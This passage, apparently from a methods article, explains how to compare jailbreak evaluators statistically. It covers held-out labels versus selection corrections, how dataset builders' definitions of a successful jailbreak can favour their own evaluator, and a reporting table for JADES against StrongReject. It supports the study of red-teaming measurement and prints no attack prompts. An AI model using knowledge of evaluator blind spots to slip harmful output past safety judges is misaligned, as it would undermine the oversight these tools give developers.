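A team can avoid the bias by choosing on some labels and scoring the winner on others. With 400 labelled replies, it could try as many prompts as it likes on 200 and then run the best one on the remaining 200. The second score has no selection bias, no matter how many variants the team tried or how similar they were, so the team doesn't need to count them. But using 200 replies for each step instead of 400 raises the standard error from 1.5 to 2.1 points and makes the team more likely to choose an inferior variant.

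A correction like that of Xu and colleagues uses all 400 replies. It suits evaluators because it allows any correlation between competitors on the same item, but it requires the item-by-item verdicts of every variant, including the rejected ones. Yang and Chen's calculation requires only the published lead, an assumed number of variants and an assumed correlation. It doesn't cover variants that a developer writes after studying the errors of earlier ones, which is how people normally improve a prompt.

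Held-out labels are therefore the better choice for evaluators in most cases. Comparing two finalists also takes fewer labels than it seems to, because only the replies on which they disagree need labeling. If they disagree on 10% of 4,000 new replies, labeling those 400 gives the difference between their agreement rates a standard error of only 0.5 points, though it doesn't give either evaluator's own agreement rate. The correction is more useful for published results, when nobody can collect new labels but the full set of verdicts is available.

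The held-out part works only once, because if the team sees a disappointing score, revises the prompt and tries again, those labels have become part of the selection. Machine learning competitions often keep a private leaderboard for this reason. Even then, Pavão points out in *How to judge a competition* that the cash prize may go to somebody whose score is not significantly different from the others', although the rules often state that chance plays no role.

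### Who built the dataset

Held-out labels from the same dataset don't help if the dataset's labels favor one of the methods being compared. The JADES team built the JailbreakQR dataset, and the JailMeter team built JailMeter-Eva. Mu notes that neither evaluator was trained on these datasets, but that an evaluator and its dataset may reflect the same assumptions about what counts as a successful jailbreak.

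This can happen without any tuning. Someone who thinks a jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is complete will write that into both the annotators' instructions and the evaluator's prompt. The evaluator then agrees with the labels partly because both follow the same definition. In JailMeter-Eva, a reply counts as a success if it shows an understanding of the request and answers it completely, clearly and on topic. JailMeter uses almost the same rule. JailbreakRadar also counts partial help as a success, so its verdicts will differ from many of these labels even if it applies its own definition perfectly.

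The choice of items can also affect the comparison. Huang and colleagues left refusals out of JailMeter-Eva, and those are the replies where StrongReject's separate refusal check is most useful.

A third dataset shows how much the definition of success can change the results. In *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026) count a jailbreak as successful only if the instructions would work. They collected 154 replies in which models deliberately gave wrong answers that looked harmful, and ran several evaluators on them with the same judge model. StrongReject called 95.5% of these replies successful and JADES 79.2%. Their own evaluator, SEAV, which checks each step of a reply against web searches, gave the lowest figure, 42.2%.

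JADES is wrong about most of the replies by this definition, though it was the best of six by the definition in JailbreakQR. The new test also has limits. An evaluator that labeled every reply a failure would get a perfect 0%, and Wu and colleagues did not check separately that each answer was wrong. They present the test as a diagnostic, and SEAV as an addition to other evaluators, not a replacement.

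A comparison is more convincing on a dataset whose builders have no stake in either finalist. For JADES and StrongReject, that dataset is JailMeter-Eva, where JADES led by 2.1 points. A user who defines harm differently can also ask independent annotators to relabel the disputed replies by the user's definition.

### What the report should contain

Readers need enough detail to check the verdict against their own margin and see which claim the results support. The table gives these details for JADES and StrongReject on JailbreakQR.

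| Entry | JADES against StrongReject |
|---|---|
| Quality score | Agreement with human labels, counting partial success as success: 92.3% against 89.5% of 400 replies |
| Reference labels | Majority vote of three annotators, in a dataset by JADES's developers |
| Margin, and when it was set | Mu set none; 2 points is an example chosen after publication |
| Unit of observation | One reply, so the result does not extend to new attack types or target models |
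| Paired table | Missing: JADES alone was right on 11 to 42 replies, StrongReject alone on 0 to 31 |
| Variants tried | Six evaluators with published prompts and thresholds and, except for HarmBench, one shared judge model; earlier trials by developers unknown |
| 90% interval for the lead | From 1.4 to 4.1 points at the narrowest, −0.8 to 6.3 at the widest |
| Claim | Non-inferiority within 2 points, if at most 63 replies are discordant; neither superiority by 2 points nor equivalence |

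The limit of 63 arises because the winner was picked from six evaluators. If the pair had been picked in advance, JADES would be non-inferior whatever the number of discordant replies. Correcting for the selection raises the requirement from 1.645 standard errors to 2.39, which JADES meets only if the two evaluators both failed on at least five of the same replies. They probably did, since they used the same judge model.

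With 41 discordant replies, the claim would hold for up to 34 candidates in total, so a moderate number of unreported variants would not overturn it. The claim is still exploratory, because the margin was chosen after the results were known.

A single file listing every evaluator's verdict on every reply, along with the question, attack type and target model, would fill most of the gaps in the table. Readers could then count the discordant replies, calculate the interval and repeat the analysis with attack types as the unit.
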